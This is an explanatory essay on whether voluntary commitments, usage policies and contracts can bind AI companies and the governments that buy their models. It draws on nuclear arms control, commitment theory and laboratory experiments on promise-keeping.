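# Can promises restrain AI developers and the governments that buy from them?

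## The promises, the parties and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish limits on what customers may do with them. These limits typically ban designing biological weapons and breaking into other people's computers. The companies also make promises about their own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Legislatures have so far required only a little of this, and most of the limits are voluntary.

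Governments now buy AI models, including for their armed forces. Suppose a company forbids some use of its model and a government signs a contract accepting the limit. Two years later, a war might make the government want exactly that use, or the company might want it because a rival is making money from it. A court, a technical lock or the prospect of losing something valuable might make the promise hold, but there may be nothing to enforce it. Such a conflict arose in early 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) over Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, concluded that officials and companies now settle the most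 important questions about how AI is used through contract negotiations, outside legislatures and international forums.

### Whom each promise binds

When a Pentagon contract with an AI company rules out a use, the term binds the Pentagon, and the company is the party entitled to complain of a breach. The people the term protects are usually not parties to the contract. Someone tracked by a surveillance system may have a claim under privacy or constitutional law, but generally cannot sue on a contract between two other parties. The company can sue, but may prefer not to because the Pentagon is its customer. Chatham House puts the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract at $200 million.

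A usage policy is a company's published rules on what its models may and may not be used for. The company writes the policy alone and makes acceptance a condition of service, so the policy binds the users. The company enforces it by refusing requests or closing accounts, and can rewrite it or grant one customer an exception. If a hospital loses its records to a hacker who used the model against the rules, it has no grounds for complaint under the policy, because the company never promised the hospital that it would enforce those rules, even if the hospital hoped it would.

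A company can also make a declared commitment by announcing what it will do or refrain from doing. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Such a commitment binds only the company that makes it, and no one gives anything in return. Employees, journalists and investors can complain if the company breaks it, and a consumer-protection agency might treat a false public statement as deception, but nobody has a right to make the company do what it announced. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts who spoke to the Associated Press that month thought Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.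 That suspicion doesn't make the commitments false, but it explains why outsiders ask what would make the companies keep them.

Companies sometimes call a limit on use a red line, meaning that they will not permit that use under any circumstances. The phrase adds emphasis but no legal force. A bare promise gives nobody a claim in court. A contract is enforceable because each side gave something for the other's promise, but it binds only those who agreed to it, whereas a statute also binds people who never agreed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise distinguishes voluntary steps by companies from government actions "that bind everyone".

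A treaty is more like a promise than a statute, even though states ratify it and lawyers call it binding. It binds only the states that joined, most treaties let them leave, and no world police force compels the ones that stay to comply. Nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research all come under treaties that Chatham House calls "imperfect but binding", and AI has no equivalent.

### Seeing a breach and stopping it

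Verification means finding out whether someone is keeping a promise. Enforcement means penalising or stopping a breach once someone knows about it. A promise can have either without the other, though people often confuse them. A company that supplies a model to a military network it cannot monitor may have an excellent contract but not know whether the customer is honouring it. A company whose monitoring catches a forbidden use has little power to enforce its terms if it depends on that customer's revenue.

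Weak verification also encourages cheating. In agreements between states, Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, each party has less to fear from cheating, has more reason to cheat first in case the other side already is, and is less likely to be stopped. The argument assumes that the parties know that verification is weak and that each fears being the only one to comply. Both assumptions seem reasonable for AI companies in a race. They fit a government and its supplier less well, because the supplier has no forbidden use of its own to start first.

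### What people mean by the nuclear comparison

Most broken contracts cost somebody money. Promises about AI cause more concern because many people, including the heads of AI companies, compare AI with nuclear weapons. Calling AI a nuclear-adjacent capability means that it comes close to nuclear weapons in how many people it could help to kill, in how much advantage it gives a state over one without it, or both.

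Early versions of the comparison were mostly about danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that leading machine-learning researchers signed a statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that Elon Musk rated AI as the greater risk. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. American officials have since been more interested in reaching advanced AI first. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a 2024 report that urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to do so, and a February 2025 speech in which the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

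Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons more than once, and not always equally strongly. At Davos in January, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A few months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described AI as a geopolitical force "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". For domestic regulation, though, the essay's models are cars, aircraft and drugs, with compulsory tests and a government power to block a release. It adds that the strongest systems might later, perhaps soon, resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". The two positions are compatible, since one concerns what AI will do for the states that own it and the other concerns how much damage a faulty or misused model can do at present.

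The clearest recent evidence of the damage AI could do comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks in every run they completed, without human help and by routes the designers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary user would not get the same results.

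Breaking into a simulated network is far less serious than destroying a city, but the test matters here because safeguards limit the public's access to that ability, and companies make promises about their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a product announcement from June, similarly warns that without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage".

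### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The strategic half of the comparison is the stronger one. Amodei imagines a country three years behind in AI as an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This is a forecast by someone who sells AI, but if it is even roughly right, states will want control of the technology. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, argues that the United States could not tolerate a private company holding such power independently. AI could also conceivably cause mass harm, through engineered pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. Gibbons adds that in both fields a single person can make the decision. A US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model, although the harm from a release comes later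 and through other people's actions.

The first difference is that governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own the leading AI models. A government that wants to use one of these models has to buy access, which is why contracts matter here.

A promise about AI has to separate bad uses from good ones, such as homework and bookkeeping, in a product that millions of people already have, whereas a nuclear agreement can often just forbid possession. The leading objection to the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use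 Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

Copying also weakens promises, because a company's promise restrains only that company's models. AISI found that V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was comparable on cyber tasks to a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the developer's control. AISI cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

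Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how easily inspectors can verify compliance. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance, but Baker finds no obvious analogue in AI. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its model is sorting invoices or surveillance records.

Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to uranium, but the sources disagree about how close. AI Frontiers points to large-scale smuggling into China, rivals who will in time copy the few dominant firms, and better algorithms that need less hardware. Baker notes that chip supply is more concentrated than uranium supply, and thinks that with enough preparation inspectors could check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. Part of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. Chip controls might help states verify a treaty on training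 very large models, but they would do little to show whether a customer is using a model it already has for a forbidden purpose.

One difference between AI and nuclear weapons may make promises about AI easier to keep. A single crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A government that honours a limit on AI therefore gives up only part of the advantage, so it has less reason to cheat than a state that has renounced the bomb.

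### Why damages are not enough

Contract law generally makes a party who breaks a contract pay the other what performance would have been worth, rather than trying to prevent the breach. Each side can then decide whether breaking the contract is worth paying the damages. If a supplier fails to deliver steel, the buyer gets it elsewhere and recovers any extra cost from the supplier. This works when money can make up for the loss, the injured party is alive to claim it, and the other party can pay.

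A catastrophe would remove all of that. If a breach led to a million deaths, and we value each at $10 million purely for the arithmetic, the loss would be $10 trillion, or 50,000 times the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. No AI company could pay that, and the people killed would have had no contract to sue under.

Damages work mainly by deterring breaches, so they can be useful even when the payment repairs nothing, but the breaker's wealth limits how much they deter. Let *q* be the chance that a breach ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss to everyone else and *W* all that the breaker owns. A court can take no more than *W*, so even if it always catches the culprit, the expected penalty is *q* × min(*L*, *W*). Suppose a company worth $500 billion could gain $1 billion from a breach with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the $10 trillion loss. Its expected penalty is $0.5 billion,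 so it would expect to profit from the breach, while the expected loss to everyone else is $10 billion. (The figures are invented, but the gap appears whenever *L* is far larger than *W*.) A government has more money than any company, but it also has a large say in when anyone may sue it.

A promise against catastrophic uses therefore has to prevent them. Mass surveillance, by contrast, does its harm gradually, so a court order that arrives partway through still prevents some of it.

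### Three tests for a promise

Monitoring can prevent harm only if it reveals a breach in time to act. An inspector might find a secret weapons plant a year before the first bomb is built, but learning of an engineered virus from hospital admissions is too late. With AI, the time between a breach and the harm could be short, and the customer may control the only records that would show the breach.

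A promise is what theorists call a credible commitment if the party making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Other people then have reason to rely on it. A party that breaks its promise might lose customers, see staff resign, face retaliation or lose in court. A penalty that would ruin a start-up may not deter a defence ministry. The gain from breaking a promise also rises in a war or a commercial race, so a promise that was safe to rely on when it was signed can become unsafe even if its wording stays the same.

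The last test is whether the bound party can drop or rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had set the safeguards cautiously and would work to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic broke no promise, and researchers with harmless questions presumably benefited. But the company made the decision alone, and it could loosen a limit for a worse reason in the same way. Governments can change their minds too. The policy writer Dean Ball, also quoted in Noahpinion, observes that the Biden administration accepted the limits in Anthropic's contract, and that the Trump administration did too at first but later no longer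 wanted them.

Amodei makes a good case for keeping promises easy to change, based on Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework, a company's published plan stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Amodei warns that with a rigid list, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can revise a voluntary framework to fix this, whereas legislation is much harder to change. But a company can also use this freedom to get out of a good promise, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether it is doing that or repairing a badly drafted one. Requiring someone other than the promiser to agree to the change would help.

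## What commitment theory says about promises without an enforcer

Thomas Hobbes thought that people need a ruler because their agreements would otherwise be worthless. In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". But he added that people do keep the rules of fair dealing when they want to and can do so safely, which leaves some room for promises that hold without a ruler.

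Economists and political scientists have since worked out how far promises can hold without an enforcer. They call a promise a credible commitment if the party making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, even with no outside enforcer. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party's promise is a credible commitment.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

A negotiator can gain by limiting their own options. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so insisting on the lower price achieves nothing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

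A promise is more credible when whoever makes it can be held to it. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right helps the corporation borrow, because lenders avoid borrowers who can walk away from a debt. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to free the victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, and may even mean it, but nothing would enforce the promise after the release, so the kidnapper can't rely on it. A government that limits when people may sue it has a milder version of the victim's problem, because the limits that protect it from lawsuits also make its promises less credible.

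Schelling also saw that the seller of the house could undo such a commitment by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A limit in a contract between an AI company and a government has the same weakness, because the two can agree to delete it without asking the people it protects. Pledging a reputation avoids this problem, since no single person can release the promiser, but it works only if the public can see both the promise and whether it was kept. Much military use of AI is secret, so a defence ministry has little reputation at stake there.

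### Why an honest promise can become irrational to keep

A promiser may be sincere and still have good reason to break the promise later. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today includes a step that will no longer be best when the time comes to take it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want houses built on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the sensible policy, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. Patents pose the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once the invention exists, society would be better off if everyone could copy it.

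The mathematics needs only two periods. Let *S* be the welfare of society, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in each period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do. People choose *x*₁ partly on the basis of the π₂ they expect. If the government waits until the second period to choose π₂, it sets

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) = 0.

If it could choose π₂ at the outset and bind itself, it would add another term to the left-hand side:

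(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

This term is the effect of the promised policy on what people did earlier, such as whether they built on the flood plain or tried to invent something. By the second period nobody can change what they did, so a government that decides again leaves the term out. Its new choice matches the promised policy only when the term is zero.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even though their policymaker takes the entire future into account. It doesn't require a selfish ruler either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households.

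An AI company or a government could easily make a promise in good faith and later have little to gain from keeping it. Suppose a company promises never to sell its model for mass surveillance, and engineers who care about that join it for less pay than they could get elsewhere. Once they have built the model, the company has already received most of the promise's benefit, and it gives up revenue whenever it turns down a surveillance contract. Or suppose a government accepts a supplier's limits to get a model. Once its staff depend on the model, the limits only get in its way.

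A company that broke its promise would find it harder to hire the engineers it needs next year, just as a government that cancelled every patent would soon run short of inventions. Whether the company keeps its promise therefore depends on how much it values those future benefits.

### The arithmetic of a self-enforcing agreement

Suppose a government renews its access to an AI model every year and would gain *g* immediately by breaking a promise to the supplier. If the supplier found out, which has probability *p*, it would withdraw or offer worse terms, and the government would lose *L* every year from the next year onwards.

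A loss next year weighs less than a loss today, partly because people are impatient and partly because the relationship might end anyway. Call the weight δ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A loss two years away then has a weight of δ², and so on, so the whole stream of losses is worth

δ*L* + δ²*L* + δ³*L* + … = δ*L*/(1 − δ).

The government suffers this only if the supplier catches it, so it keeps the promise if

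*g* ≤ *p*δ*L*/(1 − δ).

Let δ be 0.9 and the yearly penalty *L* be 1. If detection is certain, the government keeps its promise as long as the gain from breaching is no more than 9. If the supplier would notice only one breach in ten, that limit drops to 0.9. The same condition applies to a government that would breach every year until caught, because each year it weighs the same gain against the same risk.

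Impatience weakens promises as much as poor detection does. A party that fears defeat or bankruptcy may value next year only half as much as this one. Its δ is then 0.5, and the tolerable gain is only 1 even if detection is certain.

The condition also takes for granted that the injured side will carry out the punishment, which may be expensive. Schelling noticed that once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out usually hurts both parties, and both would like to find a way around it. A supplier that has threatened to cut off its largest customer is in just this position. So the inequality tells us when a promise can hold, and people must also expect the punishment for it to hold in practice. (Experimenters have tested predictions of this kind on people playing for money.)

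Suppose that the breach puts the breaker so far ahead that it no longer needs the other side. *L* falls to zero, and so does the right-hand side of the inequality, whatever *p* and δ are. Perfect monitoring doesn't help, because the injured party can see the breach but can't punish it. If a breach has a 90% chance of producing such a lead, the expected penalty shrinks to a tenth and the tolerable gain falls from 9 to 0.9, just as it did when nine breaches in ten went unnoticed. The temptation to breach also grows, because *g* now includes the value of winning.

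### Why liability is too weak against catastrophe

Companies, at least, face an enforcer, although a court cannot take more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how that limit changes behaviour. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might then spend too little on running it safely.

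Suppose an AI company has $100 billion of assets and a model that could do $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that cuts the risk of that harm by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society, but only $1 billion to the company, which can't lose more than its $100 billion. If the precaution costs $2 billion, the company will refuse it, although society would get back five times the cost.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that has taken proper care pays nothing. Suppose the risk is 3% without the precaution and 2% with it, and a court would count the precaution as proper care. Without the precaution, the company faces an expected penalty of $3 billion (3% of $100 billion). Taking it removes that penalty, so the precaution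 is now worth the $2 billion.

A negligence rule works only if judges know what proper care is, which is hard with a technology that changes every few months. It also does nothing to discourage a careful company from building something that is too dangerous no matter how carefully it is run. Compulsory insurance and bonds can partly make up for these weaknesses.

### When the promiser controls the courts

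Governments can usually afford to pay, but they make the laws and command the police, so their creditors have worried about them for centuries. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get the principal back until 1628.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this history to ask how a ruler can make a believable promise. A ruler can build a record of behaving well or accept constraints that make misbehaving difficult. In their view, the first has rarely worked for long. When war threatened their survival, rulers cared little about future loans and a great deal about money now, so in the inequality δ fell sharply just when *g* was largest.

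After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. Loans to the government went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest, so a default would also have cut off current funds. North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing for two reasons. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, so its threat to remove another was believable. Parliament also gave the new king enough tax revenue to fight France, which removed much of his motive to seize people's money.

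Lenders seem to have been convinced. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6% and 8% by the end of that decade, and 3% in the 1730s. The war increased the government's demand for loans, which should have pushed interest rates up, so the fall suggests that lenders thought the risk had shrunk. North and Weingast acknowledge that earlier changes may have helped, since the later Stuart kings had already improved the Crown's finances and begun to issue notes that lenders could sell on.

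The new rules protected lenders because people with money to lend were represented in Parliament and could now veto a default. But the people protected by a ban on surveillance have no veto over the contract that contains the ban.

Economists have also argued about whether reputation alone can make a country repay foreign loans. In 1981 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz proposed that it can, because a country that defaults can't borrow again, and it needs to borrow in bad years. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that this can't work for a small country. Under any such arrangement, the country's debt must at some point reach its peak relative to the country's prospects. The country can then stop repaying and use the money to pay in advance for foreign contracts that pay out in bad years. These contracts protect it at least as well as the loans did, for no more money, so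 being unable to borrow no longer hurts it. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend.

The proof assumes that investors compete and that the country can keep assets abroad that its old creditors cannot seize. If creditors can seize assets or block trade, Bulow and Rogoff agree that lending is possible, but only up to what those sanctions would cost the country. A default might also hurt the country's reputation more widely and set off a trade war, in which case lending is limited to what the trade war would cost. Bulow and Rogoff left open what happens when a country knows things about its economy that lenders don't.

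Part of the reasoning about a small country's debts also applies to an army's use of AI, though the two cases are very different. Losing one supplier harms a government only as much as switching to another does. If several companies sell models of similar quality, a government that breaks its promise to one of them loses little, unless the others refuse to deal with it too. North and Weingast describe medieval kings who turned on one group of lenders when another could replace it. Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

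### Promises while power is shifting

Rival states sometimes can't count on the balance between them staying much the same from one year to the next, as debtors and creditors usually can. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) shows that, because war is destructive, there is normally some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason Fearon gives for why states fail to settle on such a division is that they can't commit themselves to keep the deal.

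In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A would win today with a probability of 70%, so war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave A 65 and B 35. But B is growing quickly, and next year A's chance of winning will be only 30%. War will then be worth just 20 to A, so B can demand nearly all of the remaining 80, whatever it promised the year before. A knows this and attacks now. B would gladly have bound itself to the 65–35 split, but it has no way to do so, and it can expect only 20 from the war instead of 35.

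Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. In each, power shifts too far and too fast for a promise about how to divide things later to be believable. If the shift is small or slow, the rising side can make up for it with concessions now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it. This claim is deduced from Fearon's theory and depends on the assumption that superintelligence would shift power suddenly.

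### Costly signals and the danger of being watched

If a promise may be worthless, a party that means to keep it will want to prove that it does. Saying so isn't enough, because a liar can say the same thing. A costly signal is an action that would make someone who intended to cheat lose too much. With the best signals, an honest party loses almost nothing. The bet on the house, for example, costs the buyer $5,000 only if he gives in. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it unusable for that purpose. A country with secret plans for the island would lose a lot by this, while one without any would lose little.

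A promise is a weak signal if it is too vague to check. Schelling recalls that in 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. The announcement carried little weight because the agency had not yet fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told whether it had added or subtracted anything. A company that promises to spend "more" on safety without publishing a starting figure has the same problem.

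Even a good signal mostly shows what someone intends now. An AI company that turns down a profitable contract has shown that it currently values its rule more than that much money. A larger offer or a new chief executive could change that. Letting other people check whether a promise is kept is better, because it still works after intentions change.

But being inspected can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's: arms races are ruinously expensive, yet states rarely agree to limit their weapons and let each other inspect. They argue that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector looking for banned missiles on a military base also learns how to attack the base.

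In this model, a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. If inspections reveal only whether each side is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspections don't have to be perfect, because both sides gain from the deal and would risk losing those gains by cheating.

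Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet Iraq went on obstructing inspectors. It did so mostly at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to keep Saddam alive. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

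The United States and the Soviet Union managed better in 1987, when they agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

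Coe and Vaynman also examine the arms talks between the world wars. The arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Case studies can't establish how often this trade-off was the decisive obstacle, but they show that officials worried about it in very different periods. Its effects may vary with domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's later book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

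Military AI looks like a hard case for monitoring. A complete record of what an army asks a model would show whether the army respects a ban on domestic surveillance, but it would also reveal the army's plans to any foreign spy at the supplier. AI companies similarly fear that an inspector with enough access to examine a model could steal it. Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that ease this trade-off between monitoring and secrecy: a trusted third party that reports only whether the rules were kept, better sensors, and open societies, which have less to hide. The third party must be hard to infiltrate, as Iraq's experience with the CIA showed.

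### Why many unenforced promises hold

People do sometimes keep promises that no one can enforce. Medieval states generally honoured their debts, as North and Weingast acknowledge, which is partly why the defaults stand out. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side values future deals more than what it could gain by cheating now.

People can also arrange their dealings so that no single act of cheating gains them much. In Schelling's example, two donors each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to go first. If they split the money into many small payments, each can test the other at little risk. An AI supplier can do much the same by selling access month by month. With δ at 0.9, *L* at 1 and certain detection, a buyer would come out ahead from a single breach worth 20 but not from one worth 2, and the supplier could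 stop selling after the first breach. A supplier that hands over a copy of the model's parameters can then withhold only updates and support.

The most effective pressure to keep a promise may come from inside the organisation that made it. People in governments and companies want different things, and some will have staked their careers on the promise. If it is broken, engineers may resign, investors may object, and military lawyers may refuse to sign an order. Schelling observed that a democratic government can tie itself to a position by rousing public opinion, because retreating then damages it politically. Insiders can both notice a breach and punish it. Suppose an outsider would detect one breach in ten and the yearly penalty is 1, so that the tolerable gain is 0.9. If angry insiders triple the penalty and whistleblowers triple the chance of detection, the tolerable gain rises to 8.1,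 close to the 9 that certain detection would give with the original penalty.

These forces can also work alongside formal constraints. North and Weingast saw the institutions of 1688 as a supplement to reputation, for the emergencies in which reputation was likely to fail.

### What a race for decisive advantage breaks

The case for optimism about promises without an enforcer depends on the parties still needing each other after a breach, having time to respond, and gaining less from any single breach than from a long future of cooperation. A race for decisive advantage in AI, meaning a lead so great that its owner could impose its will on everyone else, undermines all three conditions. The winner would no longer need the loser, the loser might discover the breach too late to respond, and winning would be worth more than anything the loser could withhold. Each side also has to wonder whether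 the other has already started cheating, which makes it expect cooperation to end even sooner.

The longer a breaker's lead lasts, the less the promise restrains it. Suppose a breach puts the breaker beyond punishment for five years, after which rivals catch up and punish it as before. With δ at 0.9, *L* at 1 and certain detection, the tolerable gain falls from 9 to about 5.3. If the lead lasts twenty years, it falls to about 1.1. Recent leads in AI seem to have been much shorter, such as the five-month lead AISI found on cyber tasks. If AI Frontiers is right that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, a decisive lead may never come. But a government that expects the winner to take everything has reason to break its promises even if it is mistaken.

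Some breaches can remove their own penalty even without a race. If a government breaks a promise not to use AI for mass surveillance of its citizens, the penalty has to come from journalists, judges, opposition politicians and voters. Surveillance could show the government which of them to intimidate, so *L* might shrink with every year the breach continues.

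## Laboratory experiments on promises

In experiments with real money, many people keep promises to strangers they will never meet again, at least when breaking them would gain only a few dollars. This suggests that self-interest isn't the only reason people keep their word. They keep it much less often when a group is trying to avoid a catastrophe and doesn't know how close it is, and of these experiments, that one most resembles the situation with AI.

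### Talking, fining and doing both

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim on people sharing an easily overused resource, like a fishery. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes the game. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment. If all eight looked after only themselves, the expected total was 64. Players who couldn't talk to each other put in even more.

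After ten rounds, the researchers let some groups meet face to face before each player decided in private. Their agreements weren't binding, and players later learned only the group's total, so anyone who cheated stayed anonymous. In many rounds they kept their promises, and when the total was too high they scolded whoever was responsible. Their joint earnings rose a great deal. Other groups couldn't talk, but each player could pay a fee to fine another. They fined each other so often that the fines cost more than they gained, and a few cheaters seem to have fined cooperative players in revenge. The groups that did best could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines. They earned 90% of the possible maximum, even after paying the fines.

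A rule imposed from outside can restrain people less than discussion among themselves. In an experiment in rural Colombia that Ostrom describes, people from five villages played a similar game about using a forest and could discuss it. People from five other villages couldn't discuss it but were given a limit on how much they could take, with a one-in-sixteen chance of an inspection each round. They took more from the forest than the villagers who talked. The same could happen with AI laws that nobody has the staff to enforce. But the villagers who talked would themselves suffer from overuse, while a company and a government negotiating a ban on surveillance would not be the ones harmed by it.

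### Guilt or respect for one's own word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a two-player game at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could opt out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A never learned whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

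Being fair therefore cost B $4 and brought no reward, but 44% of the Bs still chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, 67% did. In a version where opting out paid $7, messages raised the share from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. Part of that gap probably arose because people who already meant to be fair were more willing to promise it, so the rise from 44% to 67% better measures the effect of communication.

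Charness and Dufwenberg thought that the motive was guilt about disappointing someone. Suppose B thinks that A sees a probability τ of B rolling. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so A expects 10τ dollars, and B disappoints A by that amount by taking the $14. If each dollar of disappointment makes B feel as bad as losing γ dollars would, B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10,

or when γτ is more than 0.4. A promise raises τ, because B knows that A now expects more. The data fit this account: Bs who rolled generally thought that the As expected more of them. But fair people may simply assume that others expect fairness, in which case the expectation explains nothing.

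Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to tell these apart. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, and most promised to be fair. A computer then gave one member of each pair the same choice that B had faced, with payoffs in euros. In half the pairs, it also replaced the other member with someone from a different pair. The person choosing knew about the swap and could read the newcomer's earlier messages, but the newcomer didn't know a swap had happened. Newcomers therefore expected fairness just as much as the original partners did, and disappointing them should have caused as much guilt.

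Students who had promised to be fair were fair 73% of the time when they still had their original partner, but only 54% of the time when they had a new partner to whom someone else had made that promise. The second rate is about the same as the 52% among students who had promised nothing and still had their original partner. So people seem to care about having given their own word to a particular person, not just about what that person expects.

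This is awkward for organisations, because the person who has to keep a promise is often not the one who made it. A new defence secretary or chief executive is in much the same position as a student facing a newcomer, knowing what somebody else promised and that the other side is relying on it. Unlike the students, the new leader may also have a legal duty to honour the promise, which could partly make up for not having made it personally.

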